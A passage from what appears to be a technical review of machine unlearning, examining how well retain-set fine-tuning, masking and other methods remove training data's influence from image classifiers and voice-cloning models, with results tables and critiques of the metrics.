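The term C₀(1 − γλ)^T is what remains of the original model, and it shrinks as it did under ordinary weight decay. But the theorem requires γλ to be between 1/2 and 1, so each step has to shrink the previous parameters by more than half. In the two-weight example, γλ is only 0.00005. In one CIFAR-10 run, with γλ at the edge of the required range, 30 noisy steps reduced the network's accuracy to almost zero. Ordinary fine-tuning then repaired it, and within about one pass over the data the network had overtaken one retrained from scratch. Koloskova and colleagues take this as a sign that the noisy steps had not erased everything useful.

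The savings were modest. The CIFAR-10 network reached 40% accuracy after 10 passes, compared with 18 passes for retraining, and 50% after 23 passes, compared with 30. It had only 20,000 parameters, and both accuracies are far below the 94% of an ordinary classifier. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, a publicly trained network stayed fixed and only the layers added to it were unlearned. Reaching 60% accuracy took 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining. The method also becomes harder to use as models grow, because it adds noise to every parameter.

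Running the noisy steps for longer does not solve this in general. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) shows that for non-convex models, noisy training of this kind cannot guarantee complete deletion without further constraints. Koloskova and colleagues impose such constraints, but guarantee deletion only up to a chosen ε above zero. Plain fine-tuning adds no noise and does not limit parameters or gradients, so it has no guarantee.

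### Larger steps and masked weights

A large step size can push a model out of a minimum. In the two-weight model, each step multiplies the error on the retain example by 1 − 2γ. When γ = 1.1, this factor is −1.2, so even a tiny error grows and changes sign at every step. But the weights only move back and forth along (1, 1), so the difference between them stays at 4.

In a deep network, gradients change direction as the parameters move, so the swings caused by large steps can carry the model away from its original minimum. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) derives a condition for leaving that minimum, based on the step size and the curvature of the loss. It analyses methods that alternate between lowering the retain-set loss and raising the forget-set loss, so it does not show that large steps on the retain set alone would be enough to leave the minimum.

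Moving away from the original minimum also doesn't guarantee getting closer to the retrained model. *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) constructs a small network that learns an easy shortcut when trained on all the data. Removing an arbitrarily small share of the data makes the retrained network rely on a different feature, which the original network never learned. To match the retrained model, an unlearning method would have to weaken the shortcut and also make the network learn the new feature.

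Masking addresses the leftover more directly. Ding and colleagues zero the weights on features that only the forget set uses, then fine-tune. When the forget and retain sets use separate features, this gives the same losses as retraining. When the sets share features, Ding and colleagues recommend keeping the shared weights, because discarding them can hurt performance on the retain set. They treat the remaining difference from the retrained model as negligible.

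The two-weight model is a counterexample to that last point. The forget example uses only the second input, which the retain example also uses. Keeping shared weights therefore leaves the model unchanged, and it still predicts 3 for the forget example. Setting the second weight to zero instead gives (−1, 0), and fine-tuning then moves the weights to (0.5, 1.5). The forget prediction is now 1.5, much closer to the retrained model's 1.

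Networks do not have a separate weight for each feature, so in practice Ding and colleagues choose weights by the size of their gradients. They freeze the half of the weights that matter most to the retain-set loss, then train the rest to give the forget examples random wrong labels while also training on the retain set. When they removed randomly chosen CIFAR-100 images, their method reached an unlearning accuracy of 23.5%, compared with 24.8% for the retrained model and 0.1% for plain fine-tuning. Its test accuracy was 69.2%, compared with the retrained model's 74.6%. These results do not show how much of the improvement over plain fine-tuning came from freezing weights, because their method also trained on the forget set and plain fine-tuning did not.

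Fine-tuning cannot fully repair the side effects of random labels either. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that fine-tuning can make the model match a retrained one on the retain set while leaving errors on other inputs close to the forget examples. As before, this happens because fine-tuning corrects only what affects the model's predictions on the retained examples.

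### How much of this holds for deep networks

Deep networks fit their training data closely but not exactly. With the usual classification loss, a network that gives the right label a probability of 99.9% still has an error of 0.001. Fine-tuning will therefore move the parameters a little, which may or may not cause forgetting.

*How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) gives a simple rule for one small step:

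change in forget-set loss ≈ −step size × (forget-set gradient · retain-set gradient)

The dot stands for multiplying the two gradients parameter by parameter and adding the results. If the total is positive, a step on the retain set also lowers the forget-set loss. This happened to the two-weight model at (−0.9, 2.8), while at (−0.9, 2.94) the total was negative and the forget-set loss rose slightly.

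In ordinary networks the total may well be positive. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) compares the two gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 when their directions are identical. The similarity was 0.990 for a simple convolutional network and 0.999 for a ResNet before grokking, a late jump in performance on new data that some networks show after very long training. A step on the retain set would then help the model on the forget set almost as much as a step on the forget set itself.

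Suppose instead that training has reached an exact minimum of the combined loss without fitting every example. The gradients of all the examples then add up to zero, so those of the retained examples must cancel those of the forget examples. Fine-tuning starts by forgetting, but only weakly, because the average retain-set gradient is smaller than the average forget-set gradient by the ratio of the two sets' sizes. That ratio is about 1 to 15,000 for the ten speakers whom Kim and colleagues tried to remove. Training of large models rarely ends at an exact minimum, so this figure only illustrates how weak the initial forgetting can be.

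Experiments mostly support this. Block and colleagues trained a small network on points from a sine curve, together with forget points that all had the value 1.5, and measured the largest gap between the network's output and the curve. After 100 passes of fine-tuning on the retain set, the median gap was 1.85, and after 1,000 it was still 1.58. Their own method reached 1.07 and 0.84 at the same points. Adding weight decay helped only a little, with a gap of 1.29 after 1,000 passes. Gradient ascent had a gap of 27.7 after 100 passes, so the forget-set gradient, which their theorem sets to zero, did considerable harm in practice.

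In another of their tests, fine-tuning moved the network part of the way towards behaving like a retrained one. The original network had to recognise handwritten digits by shape, because their colours were unreliable. In the retain set, colour alone gave the answer, and a retrained network would use it. After ten passes over a tenth of the retain set, the fine-tuned network's answers matched the colour 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

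Alon and Dar (2025), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the effect of model size by varying the width of several image classifiers. One method they tried was Jia and colleagues' sparse fine-tuning, which uses only the retain set and adds a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. It failed to make networks misclassify the forget examples, and failed more clearly in networks wide enough to fit all their training data. Methods that also used the forget set succeeded in those wide networks. The linear theory predicts this pattern. But Alon and Dar treated the most possible errors on the forget examples as the best result, and a retrained model would also miss that goal whenever it classifies those examples correctly.

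Fine-tuning leaves traces of more than one kind of data. The audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues gave a lower bound on ε of 81.5 for randomly chosen CIFAR-100 images, and 84 when the forget and retain sets came from largely different classes. For a small language model trained on Shakespeare, the bound was 16.06.

Dolgova and colleagues report the clearest exception to the idea that fine-tuning changes little. They removed 20% of CIFAR-100 from a small vision transformer and used photographs of flowers to measure how much of the retrained model's feature set was missing from each of the other models. The original model scored 0.049 and the fine-tuned one 0.139, so fine-tuning had changed the features considerably and taken them further from the retrained model. The linear theory explains well why training on the retain set doesn't reliably cause forgetting, but it doesn't predict how a deep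 network will change if fine-tuning does alter it.

### Why catastrophic forgetting is unreliable

The hope that a model will lose the forget set's effect on its own as it trains further rests on catastrophic forgetting. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their result seems to conflict with this phenomenon. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes catastrophic forgetting as happening when a model trains on new data. New data produces large errors, and correcting them can overwrite what the same parameters did before. The retain set is old data that the model already handles well, so there is little error to correct.

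Fine-tuning on new data can also remove the wrong thing. Suppose the developers fine-tune the two-weight model on x = (1, 0) with y = 1, without repeating the retain example. The weights move from (−1, 3) to (1, 3). The model now predicts 4 instead of 2 for the retain example and still predicts 3 for the forget example. Training on the new example and the retain example together would have led to (1, 1), but only because no other weights fit both.

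## How far fine-tuning gets in image classifiers

Published measurements of retain-set fine-tuning vary widely. Two groups removed one class at a time from CIFAR-10 using ResNet-18, a small classifier with about eleven million parameters that most of the tests below also use. After fine-tuning, one group's network still recognised 92% of the removed photographs, while the other's recognised none. Published results differ mainly because researchers removed different kinds of forget set, fine-tuned more or less aggressively, and judged success by different measures.

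### Removing a whole class

Ding and colleagues fine-tuned for ten passes at a step size of 0.01. Unlearning accuracy was 100% for the retrained network and 8.36% for the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned network kept almost all of its accuracy on the other classes, and a membership attack classed 40.76% of the removed images as absent from its training data, compared with 100% after retraining. The paper prints these results twice, and its first table swaps the headings for retain-set accuracy and the membership attack, so retain-set accuracy appears to have fallen to 41% when it was 99.92%.

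Fine-tuning took about two and a half minutes, while retraining took 82. Two methods that also trained on the removed images, with random labels, reached an unlearning accuracy above 99.7% as quickly as fine-tuning ran, so forgetting the class did not require more time.

Mirlach and colleagues removed each of the ten classes in turn and averaged the results. Their fine-tuned networks classified none of the removed images correctly, exactly like the retrained ones, but they also lost much of their accuracy on everything else:

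| Experiment | Model | Retain-set accuracy | Forget-set accuracy | Test accuracy on the nine remaining classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Retrained | 100.00% | 0.00% | 94.8% |
| Ding and colleagues | Fine-tuned | 99.92% | 91.64% | 94.4% |
| Mirlach and colleagues | Retrained | 100.00% | 0.00% | 94.6% |
| Mirlach and colleagues | Fine-tuned | 86.37% | 0.00% | 82.9% |

The last column needs an adjustment to make the two experiments comparable. Mirlach and colleagues tested on all ten classes and reported accuracies of 85.16% and 74.59%. A network that never predicts the removed class gets that tenth of the test images wrong, so dividing by 0.9 gives its accuracy on the other nine classes. Ding and colleagues must have left the removed class out of their test, since a network that never predicts it could not otherwise score above 90%.

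The outcomes probably differ because of the step size. Training on a retained photograph lowers the probability of every label except its own, including the one missing from the retain set. In a well-trained network, the missing label's probability is already close to zero on the retained images, so small steps change little. Large steps create new errors on those images, and correcting them can repeatedly lower the missing label's probability, which no retained example raises again. Mirlach and colleagues tried step sizes from 0.005 to 0.1 but did not report which one they selected. They made only about 320 updates, roughly a tenth as many as Ding and colleagues, yet changed the network far more, which suggests that they used larger steps.

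Fine-tuning did more damage to Swin-T, a vision transformer with about 28 million parameters, on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes. When Mirlach and colleagues removed groups of 20 related classes, the fine-tuned model again classified none of the removed images correctly, but its accuracy on the retain set fell from almost 100% to 53%.

### Removing part of a class

When only half of a CIFAR-10 class is in the forget set, the other half stays in the retain set, so fine-tuning still trains the network on that label. Fine-tuning then caused almost no forgetting. The fine-tuned network classified 99.99% of the forget-set images correctly, compared with 90.62% for a network retrained from scratch. With Swin-T and half of a 20-class group, the figures were 99.89% for fine-tuning and 52.38% for retraining.

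Mirlach and colleagues summarise each method by its average gap, the mean distance from the retrained model across retain-set accuracy, forget-set accuracy, test accuracy and the AUC of a membership attack. In the CIFAR-10 half-class test, the gap was 3.94 points for the fine-tuned network and 3.84 for the original network, so fine-tuning was marginally worse than leaving the network unchanged.

The researchers tuned the step size separately for whole and half classes, so the contrast between the two cases does not come purely from the forget set. If they tuned for a small average gap, they had a strong reason to accept damage when removing a whole class, because leaving forget-set accuracy at 100% would add 25 points to the gap there, but only about two points in the half-class case.

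The tests by Ding and colleagues allow a cleaner comparison between whole classes and scattered images, since they fine-tuned with the same step size and number of passes throughout:

| Forget set | Unlearning accuracy, fine-tuned | Unlearning accuracy, retrained | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One CIFAR-10 class | 8.36% | 100.00% | 8% |
| Random CIFAR-10 images | 0.18% | 5.80% | 3% |
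| One CIFAR-100 class | 12.04% | 100.00% | 12% |
| Random CIFAR-100 images | 0.11% | 24.75% | 0.4% |

Whole classes were easier to forget than scattered images, but gentle fine-tuning did not come close to retraining on either.

### A matching score that hides damage

Random forget sets can also give the impression that fine-tuning works almost perfectly. Mirlach and colleagues removed 1% of the CIFAR-100 training pool, about 450 photographs, from a ResNet-18:

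| Measure | Original | Fine-tuned | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-set accuracy | 99.98% | 91.98% | 99.98% |
| Forget-set accuracy | 100.00% | 75.63% | 75.18% |
| Test accuracy | 75.52% | 66.67% | 75.33% |
| Membership inference attack (AUC) | 76.09% | 59.76% | 49.88% |

Fine-tuning lowered the network's accuracy on all three sets, and its forget-set accuracy happened to end up within half a point of the retrained network's. But the fine-tuned network is nine points more accurate on the forget set than on the test set, whereas the retrained network is equally accurate on both, so the fine-tuned network still retains some of what it learned from the forget-set photographs.

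Accuracy suggests that roughly 37% of the forget set's effect remained after fine-tuning. The original network was 24.5 points more accurate on the forget set than on the test set, and fine-tuning reduced the difference to 9.0 points. The AUC of the membership attack gives a similar estimate of 38%, since it was 26.2 points higher for the original network than for the retrained network, and 9.9 points higher for the fine-tuned network than for the retrained one.

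Even the match in forget-set accuracy is between averages over three runs. The fine-tuned networks' forget-set accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.7 points, about ten times the difference between the two averages, so individual runs could be well above or below the retrained model.

With other data and another architecture, fine-tuning again came close to retraining in forget-set accuracy but had lower test accuracy. After 1% of CIFAR-10 was removed, fine-tuning scored 94.67% on the forget set and 90.90% on the test set, while retraining scored 94.22% and 94.34%. With Swin-T on Tiny-ImageNet, fine-tuning was within about two points of retraining on the forget set but more than eight points below it on the test set.

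In the CIFAR-100 test, every method that brought the attack's AUC below 60% had a test accuracy at least 4.9 points lower than the retrained network's. ReGUn, which Mirlach and colleagues propose, trains the network to respond to forget images as it does to held-out images. It lost 6.1 points of test accuracy, compared with 8.7 for fine-tuning, and lowered the AUC to 46.91%. Its average gap was 3.01 points, compared with 7.04 for fine-tuning and 12.84 for the original network.

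Ding and colleagues got nearly the opposite result for random CIFAR-100 images. Their fine-tuned network forgot almost nothing and had a test accuracy of 75.45%, slightly above the retrained network's 74.57%. The two experiments look like different points on one trade-off, in which more aggressive fine-tuning removes more of the forget set's effect but also lowers the network's accuracy.

A larger forget set can make fine-tuning look better even when the fine-tuned network is no better. When Mirlach and colleagues removed half of the CIFAR-100 training pool, the gap in test accuracy between fine-tuning and retraining shrank from 8.7 points to 4.1. The fine-tuned network's accuracy fell to 61.64%, but the retrained network's fell further, by almost ten points to 65.77%, because it had fewer than half as many photographs to learn from.

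### Tuning against a retrained model

Fine-tuning does better in *Deep Unlearn*, an older comparison by Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) of 18 methods on five image datasets. They used ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, removed a random 10% of the training data each time, and repeated every test from ten different initial networks. They concluded that fine-tuning is a reliable baseline with properly chosen settings. Gradient ascent, another common baseline, consistently did poorly.

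Cadet and colleagues tried 300 configurations of each method for each combination of network and dataset. They scored each configuration on how far its accuracy was from the retrained model's on the retain, forget and validation sets, and on how well a membership attack could tell forget images from validation images. The attack counted as much as the three accuracy gaps together. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but a company that wants to avoid retraining has no retrained model to tune against. It would have to choose settings another way, perhaps on a smaller practice problem, and might do worse than the benchmark suggests.

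"Reliable" here means consistent across datasets. Cadet and colleagues also used a stronger attack, U-LiRA, which examines each example separately. It compares the outputs of models that have unlearned the example with those of models that never trained on it. They report that two other methods, Masked-Small-Gradients and Convolution-Transpose, resist this attack, but they describe fine-tuning only as consistent.

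Convolution-Transpose, which came fifth in the 2023 unlearning competition, adds one step to retain-set fine-tuning. It first swaps the rows and columns of the weights in the network's convolutional layers, which disrupts what they compute, and then trains on the retain set. As Cadet and colleagues describe them, five of the competition's top seven methods don't use the forget set. These five first disturb the network by adding noise, pruning weights, resetting layers or transposing filters, and then repair it with other data. The disturbance can destroy some of what plain fine-tuning would leave in place.

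### Correcting wrong labels

Fine-tuning works well for repairing a network trained on mislabelled photographs. The most direct comparison, de Santana and Cordeiro's *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026), treated the mislabelled photographs as the forget set and tested five unlearning methods on ResNet-18 networks, judging them by test accuracy and running time. In one CIFAR-10 test with 40% asymmetric noise (labels switched between similar-looking classes), the original network reached 89.36% accuracy, the retrained one 93.27% and the fine-tuned one 92.79%. Fine-tuning recovered 88% of the lost accuracy in less than a minute, and no other method had a higher average.

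The advantage in running time was largest on Food-101N, a collection of 310,000 food photographs with about 20% wrong labels:

| Method | Test accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no correction | 71.30% | – |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 72.84% | 36 minutes |
| Random relabelling of the forget set | 73.10% | 41 minutes |
| Retraining | 74.19% | 422 minutes |

Fine-tuning achieved just over half of retraining's improvement in less than a tenth of the time. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small difference between fine-tuning and relabelling may be due to chance.

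The type of label error also mattered. When 80% of CIFAR-10 labels were random, fine-tuning reached 76.79% accuracy, while MUNBa, which balances the gradients of the forget and retain sets at every step, reached 79.73%. When the errors depended on what each photograph showed, relabelling was generally more accurate than fine-tuning. De Santana and Cordeiro suggest that these systematic errors become embedded in what the network has learned, so disrupting them directly helps.

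These results are compatible with fine-tuning's poor record elsewhere because they measure accuracy on new photographs, which can improve while the network still retains the wrong labels it learned for old ones. De Santana and Cordeiro ran no membership tests and say their conclusions concern recovered accuracy, not certified forgetting.

In one group of tests, moving closer to the retrained model lowered the network's accuracy. The forget set contained open-set noise, meaning photographs that belong to none of the classes but carry one of their labels. De Santana and Cordeiro created it by giving CIFAR-100 images random CIFAR-10 labels. With 30% of such noise, the original network reached 95.11% accuracy, the retrained one 93.77% and the fine-tuned one 93.31%. Fine-tuning came within half a point of the retrained model and so lost almost two points of accuracy. With 60% noise, the original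 network again reached 95.11%, and the retrained one only 90.98%. They attribute this to retraining having fewer images to work with, and to even arbitrarily labeled photographs helping a network learn useful visual features.

The size of this effect is uncertain. The original network had exactly the same accuracy at both noise levels, about as high as a network trained on clean CIFAR-10. That is surprising if, as the description of the datasets states, unrelated images had replaced 30% and then 60% of the training photographs. If the original network learned from more genuine CIFAR-10 photographs than the retrained one, the comparison exaggerates the harm of retraining. Either way, a retrained model can be less accurate than the original, so a developer who only wants accuracy should compare the two before trying to imitate the retrained one. For someone who has withdrawn their data, the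 retrained model would remain a sensible reference, and removing the data would mean accepting the lower accuracy.

### Step size and length of training

None of these four papers reports the effect of changing only the step size. Mirlach et al. and Cadet et al. both searched over settings and reported results for the best ones. The importance of step size is therefore an inference from comparing experiments that also differ in other ways.

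The evidence on length is indirect too. Mirlach and colleagues gave every iterative method a number of updates that depended on the size of the forget set, so fine-tuning ran for longer when there was more to remove. With batches of 128, this works out as follows for CIFAR-100:

| Share of training pool removed | Fine-tuning updates | Attack AUC, fine-tuned | Attack AUC, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
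| 1% | about 40 | 59.76% | 49.88% |
| 10% | about 360 | 61.33% | 50.71% |
| 50% | about 1,760 | 59.43% | 50.43% |

The attack was about as successful after 44 times as many updates. This suggests that longer training alone does not solve the problem, but the forget set also grew, and the selected step size may have changed.

### Share and quality of the retain set

Ding and colleagues varied the share of the retain set used for fine-tuning only in their simulated linear model, where it made no difference to the forget loss. The only evidence for real networks is indirect. The 40 updates in the 1% test could cover at most 5,120 of about 40,000 retained photographs, or 13%. Fine-tuning on that small share changed the network considerably and lowered its accuracy on the whole retain set. A larger share might have limited the damage, but the experiment had too few updates to show whether it would.

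De Santana and Cordeiro showed directly that the quality of the retain set matters. Any mislabelled photographs that developers miss remain in the retain set, so fine-tuning keeps training the network on them. The researchers assumed that developers had found 25% of the wrong labels, then raised the figure in steps to 100%. Test accuracy rose at each step, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and with 20%, 50% or 80% random label noise. Even when developers found only some of the wrong labels, fine-tuning improved substantially on the original network.

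### Sparsity

Mirlach and colleagues tested sparsity more directly by comparing fine-tuning with and without Jia and colleagues' sparsity penalty. The sparse version had a smaller average gap in 11 of 12 cases, which covered four combinations of network and dataset and three sizes of random forget set. The improvement was less than one point in nine of those 11. They tuned the step size separately for each version, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference.

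The penalty helped most when removing half of Tiny-ImageNet from Swin-T. The average gap fell from 5.70 to 4.05 points and the attack's AUC from 61.46% to 55.23%, although test accuracy fell by about two points. In the test that removed half of a CIFAR-10 class, the penalty made no visible difference, and the network still classified 99.99% of the removed photographs correctly.

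## Voice cloning: neither retraining nor fine-tuning removes a speaker's voice

A classifier retrained without a class can no longer recognize it, but a voice-cloning model retrained without a speaker can still imitate that speaker, because the user supplies a sample of the voice. Kim and colleagues found that retraining and fine-tuning on the retain set changed the imitation little.

### How a model copies an unfamiliar voice

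Given a few seconds of a person's speech, a zero-shot text-to-speech model can read a text aloud in that person's voice without needing training on them. Kim and colleagues used VoiceBox, which learns by filling gaps in recordings. It receives the audio around the gap, the text and the timing of each speech sound, and turns random noise into the missing speech in small steps. The missing speech and the surrounding audio come from the same speaker, so the model makes smaller errors if it matches the surrounding voice.

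When someone uses the trained model, a three-second voice sample replaces the visible audio, and the model fills the gap with speech that matches the new text. Every speaker in the training data helps train the model to continue whatever voice it receives, so removing ten speakers out of thousands makes little difference.

### Ten speakers out of 7,000

The training data, LibriHeavy, contains recordings of about 7,000 people. Kim and colleagues chose the ten speakers at random from the middle half of the collection by amount of audio, which ranged from 7 to 77 minutes per speaker. They kept about five minutes per speaker for testing and used the rest for unlearning.

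The speaker-verification model that scored the imitations turns a recording into a list of numbers describing the voice. The score is the cosine similarity between the numbers for the sample and those for the generated speech. Kim and colleagues also scored pairs of real recordings from LibriSpeech, a separate collection. Scores averaged 0.66 for pairs from the same person and 0.09 for pairs from different people. The middle half of the different-person scores lay between 0.02 and 0.17.

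The original model trained for 500,000 steps, and so did the retrained one. Fine-tuning added 145,000 steps on the retain set. The last four methods in this table also used the forget set:

| Model | Similarity, forgotten speakers | Share of gap closed | Similarity, other speakers | Word errors, forgotten speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | – | 0.649 | 2.1% |
| Retrained | 0.687 | 4% | 0.643 | 2.2% |
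| Fine-tuned on the retain set | 0.675 | 6% | 0.658 | 2.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.402 | 57% | 0.437 | 5.0% |
| KL method | 0.179 | 98% | 0.408 | 47.2% |
| Sample-guided unlearning | 0.194 | 96% | 0.523 | 2.5% |
| Teacher-guided unlearning | 0.169 | 100% | 0.631 | 2.4% |

The gap here runs from the original model's similarity score of 0.708 down to 0.17, which is still fairly high for two different people. If the gap is instead measured down to 0.09, the average for two different people, retraining closed 3% of it, fine-tuning 5% and teacher-guided unlearning 87%.

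The retrained model's score of 0.687 is slightly above the average for two genuine recordings of the same person. This is less surprising because the original model could already copy voices it hadn't been trained on. It scored 0.649 on the table's "other speakers", who come from LibriSpeech and don't appear in LibriHeavy. The retrained model hadn't been trained on the ten forgotten speakers either, and it copied them about as well as it copied the other speakers.

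Fine-tuning did no worse than retraining here, unlike in most of the image-classifier failures, where it fell short of the retrained model. The fine-tuned speech model would therefore pass a test of how closely it matches the retrained one, even though it can still imitate the narrator's voice. Both models fail because removing a person's recordings doesn't remove the ability to imitate that person.

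The order of the two scores means little. Kim and colleagues ran an analysis of variance, which tests whether several groups share the same average, and found a highly significant effect of method on similarity (F = 502, p < 0.001). But the test covered all the methods together, and the four with large drops would be enough to produce that result. They did not compare the original, retrained and fine-tuned models in pairs, or report how much scores vary between training runs. The drops of 0.021 and 0.033 could therefore be chance or a small real effect of losing the recordings.

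A longer fine-tuning run would probably not have helped. Teacher-guided unlearning ran for the same 145,000 steps, and its similarity to the forgotten speakers fell sharply within the first tenth of them. In *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, Lee, Shin and Lee (2026) also fine-tuned a different model, F5-TTS, on its retain set. After 52 hours on two graphics processors, similarity to ten opted-out speakers had gone from 0.657 to 0.656. They used another speaker-verification model, so their scores are not comparable with those in the table.

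People who object to voice cloning often object to the imitation itself. In September 2026, a Tokyo court ruled on a TikTok account that had used an AI-generated voice resembling the actor Kenjiro Tsuda's to narrate more than 180 videos. *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that the defendant argued the voice sounded like Tsuda's but was not his. But the court found that exploiting the voice's commercial appeal infringed Tsuda's publicity rights. A company facing such a complaint would gain almost nothing by retraining without the actor's recordings.

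### Teaching the model to use a random voice

Kim and colleagues propose teacher-guided unlearning (TGU), which trains the model to ignore voice samples from the forgotten speakers. It relies on VoiceBox's ability to generate speech from text without a sample, in a voice that depends on the random noise it starts from.

For each forget-set recording, a frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, reads the text without a sample. The model under training gets the same text along with audio of the forgotten speaker, and learns to reproduce the teacher's speech. The teacher's voice changes each time, so the sample gives no clue to the right voice. On retain-set recordings, training continues as usual. The combined loss is:

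total loss = 0.2 × retain loss + 0.8 × forget loss

Forget recordings come up only about 20% of the time, which roughly offsets their larger weight.

Kim and colleagues wanted random voices because somebody could reverse a fixed change. If the model always raised the narrator's pitch, for example, a user could lower it again. Training also needs speech in another voice with exactly the same timing, which the teacher provides because natural recordings do not come in such pairs. Their simpler method, sample-guided unlearning, avoids the need for matched pairs by joining a forgotten speaker's clip to someone else's and training the model to fill in the second clip. The model then has audio on only one side of the gap, and its imitation of other speakers worsened much more than with the teacher method.

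With TGU, similarity for other speakers fell from 0.649 to 0.631, or 2.8%, and the word error rate on their speech rose from 2.1% to 2.5%. The damage was worse early in training, so a large part of the run went into repairing other voices. The model also became slightly worse at replacing noisy stretches of a recording, and the speech it produced without a sample was less like the natural range of voices.

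Twenty-five listeners confirmed the main result. They rated how similar the generated voice was to the sample, from 1 to 5. For the forgotten speakers, the original model averaged 4.44 and TGU averaged 1.28. Real recordings of the same speakers averaged 3.89, lower than the original model's score, perhaps because the instructions also asked about background noise and acoustic conditions, which a model can copy from the sample. The listeners did not rate the retrained or fine-tuned models.

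### Measuring randomness

A low similarity score can come from a random voice, a fixed replacement voice or plain noise. Kim and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called spk-ZRF (speaker-Zero Retrain Forgetting). For each test item, the model under test reads a text with the speaker's sample, and the original model reads it without one. The speaker-verification model describes both voices, and a standard formula (softmax) turns each description into a probability distribution. The score is:

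spk-ZRF = 1 − average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical, so a score near 1 is meant to show that the voice is as random as it would be without a sample. On the forgotten speakers, the original and retrained models both scored 0.846, the fine-tuned model 0.853 and TGU 0.871. The KL method scored lowest, at 0.810, which helps to show that its low similarity score reflects a failure.

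The measure is hard to interpret on its own. The original model scored 0.857 on other speakers, whom it copied faithfully, so the scores for faithful copying and random voices differ by only about 0.014. The measure also compares voices one pair at a time, so it doesn't show how much the outputs vary. A model that always used one average-sounding voice could score as well as one that used random voices, because an average voice is fairly close to all the others. A plot of the generated voices for eight forgotten speakers is better evidence of randomness, because TGU's outputs were mixed together instead of forming a group for each speaker.

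### Why gradient ascent and the KL method failed

Gradient ascent, which Kim and colleagues call Negative Gradient, raises the forget-set error without limit and does not specify what the model should produce instead. It also used only the forgotten speakers' recordings, so no retain loss helped preserve the other voices. Similarity for the other speakers fell to 0.437, barely above the 0.402 for the forgotten speakers, and word errors on the other speakers' speech almost tripled.

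The KL method does include a retain term, which trains the model to stay close to the original model's output for retained speakers. For forgotten speakers, the method trains the model to move as far as possible from the original output. It measures the difference with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which also has no upper limit, and the model can increase it by changing the voice or by garbling the words. Almost half the words for forgotten speakers were wrong, and Kim and colleagues describe the output as noise. They attribute this to VoiceBox learning voice and spoken content together, which makes it hard to change one without the other.

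The researchers tried step sizes from 0.00001 down to 0.00000001 for both methods and reported the best results, so a poor step size is an unlikely explanation. TGU avoids the problem by giving the model a definite target: clear speech with the right words in another voice.

### A speaker who was never in the training data

Kim and colleagues also tried to remove a speaker from LibriTTS, a collection the original model had never used. The original model's imitation of this speaker had a similarity score of 0.678. TGU lowered the score to 0.186, and sample-guided unlearning lowered it to 0.157. After TGU, the similarity for other speakers was 0.630.

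If a person's recordings were never in the training data, retraining without them just repeats the original training. The original model therefore already meets the retraining standard for this person, even though it copies their voice well. A narrator who had never worked with the company could make the same complaint as one who had.

Lee and colleagues say that retraining-based methods such as TGU cannot handle people outside the training set. The LibriTTS test contradicts this, although the provider needs recordings of the person and another round of training. People whose voices the provider has never collected would therefore have to choose between handing over recordings and risking imitation.

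### How a removed voice comes back

The company would also have to keep the voice suppressed as the model changes. Kim and colleagues tested whether an attacker could undo TGU by training the model on the ten forgotten speakers. With 15 minutes of audio per speaker, similarity to them rose to 0.735, above the original 0.708. With one minute per speaker, similarity stayed at 0.162.

The paper does not count the first result as recovery because the model lost most of its ability to copy anyone else, with similarity for other speakers falling to 0.303. It compares the result to building an ordinary speech model for particular people, which an attacker with enough audio could do anyway. That is a fair point about what TGU can prevent, but an attacker who wants only the narrator's voice would still have succeeded.

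Removing one speaker's voice can bring back a voice removed earlier, even without any recordings of the earlier speaker. In *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference*, follow-up work that shares three of the researchers, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) handled removal requests one at a time and deleted each person's recordings afterwards. TGU lowered the first speaker's similarity score from 0.721 to 0.164, but using it on a second speaker raised the first speaker's score to 0.612, reversing 80% of the drop. A third request then raised the second speaker's score from 0.198 to 0.546.

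They trace this to the retain loss, which trains the model to copy voices in general while nothing keeps the earlier speakers suppressed. Other people's recordings were enough to restore the model's ability to imitate a speaker, which is good evidence that the ability comes from those recordings. It also suggests that fine-tuning on the retain set could undo a successful removal.

Repeating TGU for all past speakers at every request would require the company to keep the recordings it had agreed to delete. Kim, Kang and colleagues instead propose CORTIS, which changes only the 30% of parameters that matter most for the new speaker relative to earlier speakers and the retain set. It also removes from each update any part that lies along the main directions used for earlier removals. After five requests, all five speakers scored below 0.18. CORTIS degraded other voices more than a single use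 of TGU did, with similarity at 0.527, 19% below the original model's.

### Blocking a voice at the time of use

Lee and colleagues' method, TruS, involves no further training. It leaves the parameters of F5-TTS unchanged and alters the model's activations, the numbers passed between layers, while the model generates speech.

TruS first averages the activations produced by samples from 30 retained speakers. When somebody asks for an opted-out voice, it subtracts this average from the activations for that voice and scales the result to length 1. This gives a direction S, which represents how the speaker differs from the average. TruS then changes the activations X:

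new activations = X − 1.2 × (X · S) × S

X · S is the amount of X that lies along S. A multiplier of 1 would bring that amount to exactly zero, and 1.2 takes it slightly past zero. TruS skips the layers where the speaker is most like the average. In the other layers, it intervenes only at steps where the difference is larger than usual for that layer.

TruS lowered similarity from 0.657 to 0.477 for ten speakers in the training data. For ten speakers outside it, similarity fell from 0.668 to 0.488, while word errors rose from 2.0% to 3.3%. Other voices are unaffected if the system applies TruS only to opted-out speakers. Sample-guided unlearning reached the lowest score, 0.106, but badly damaged other voices. TruS moved similarity about a third of the way to that score. Lee and colleagues did not report similarity scores for real recordings of different people or run a listening test, so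 it is unclear whether a listener would still recognise the speaker at 0.477.

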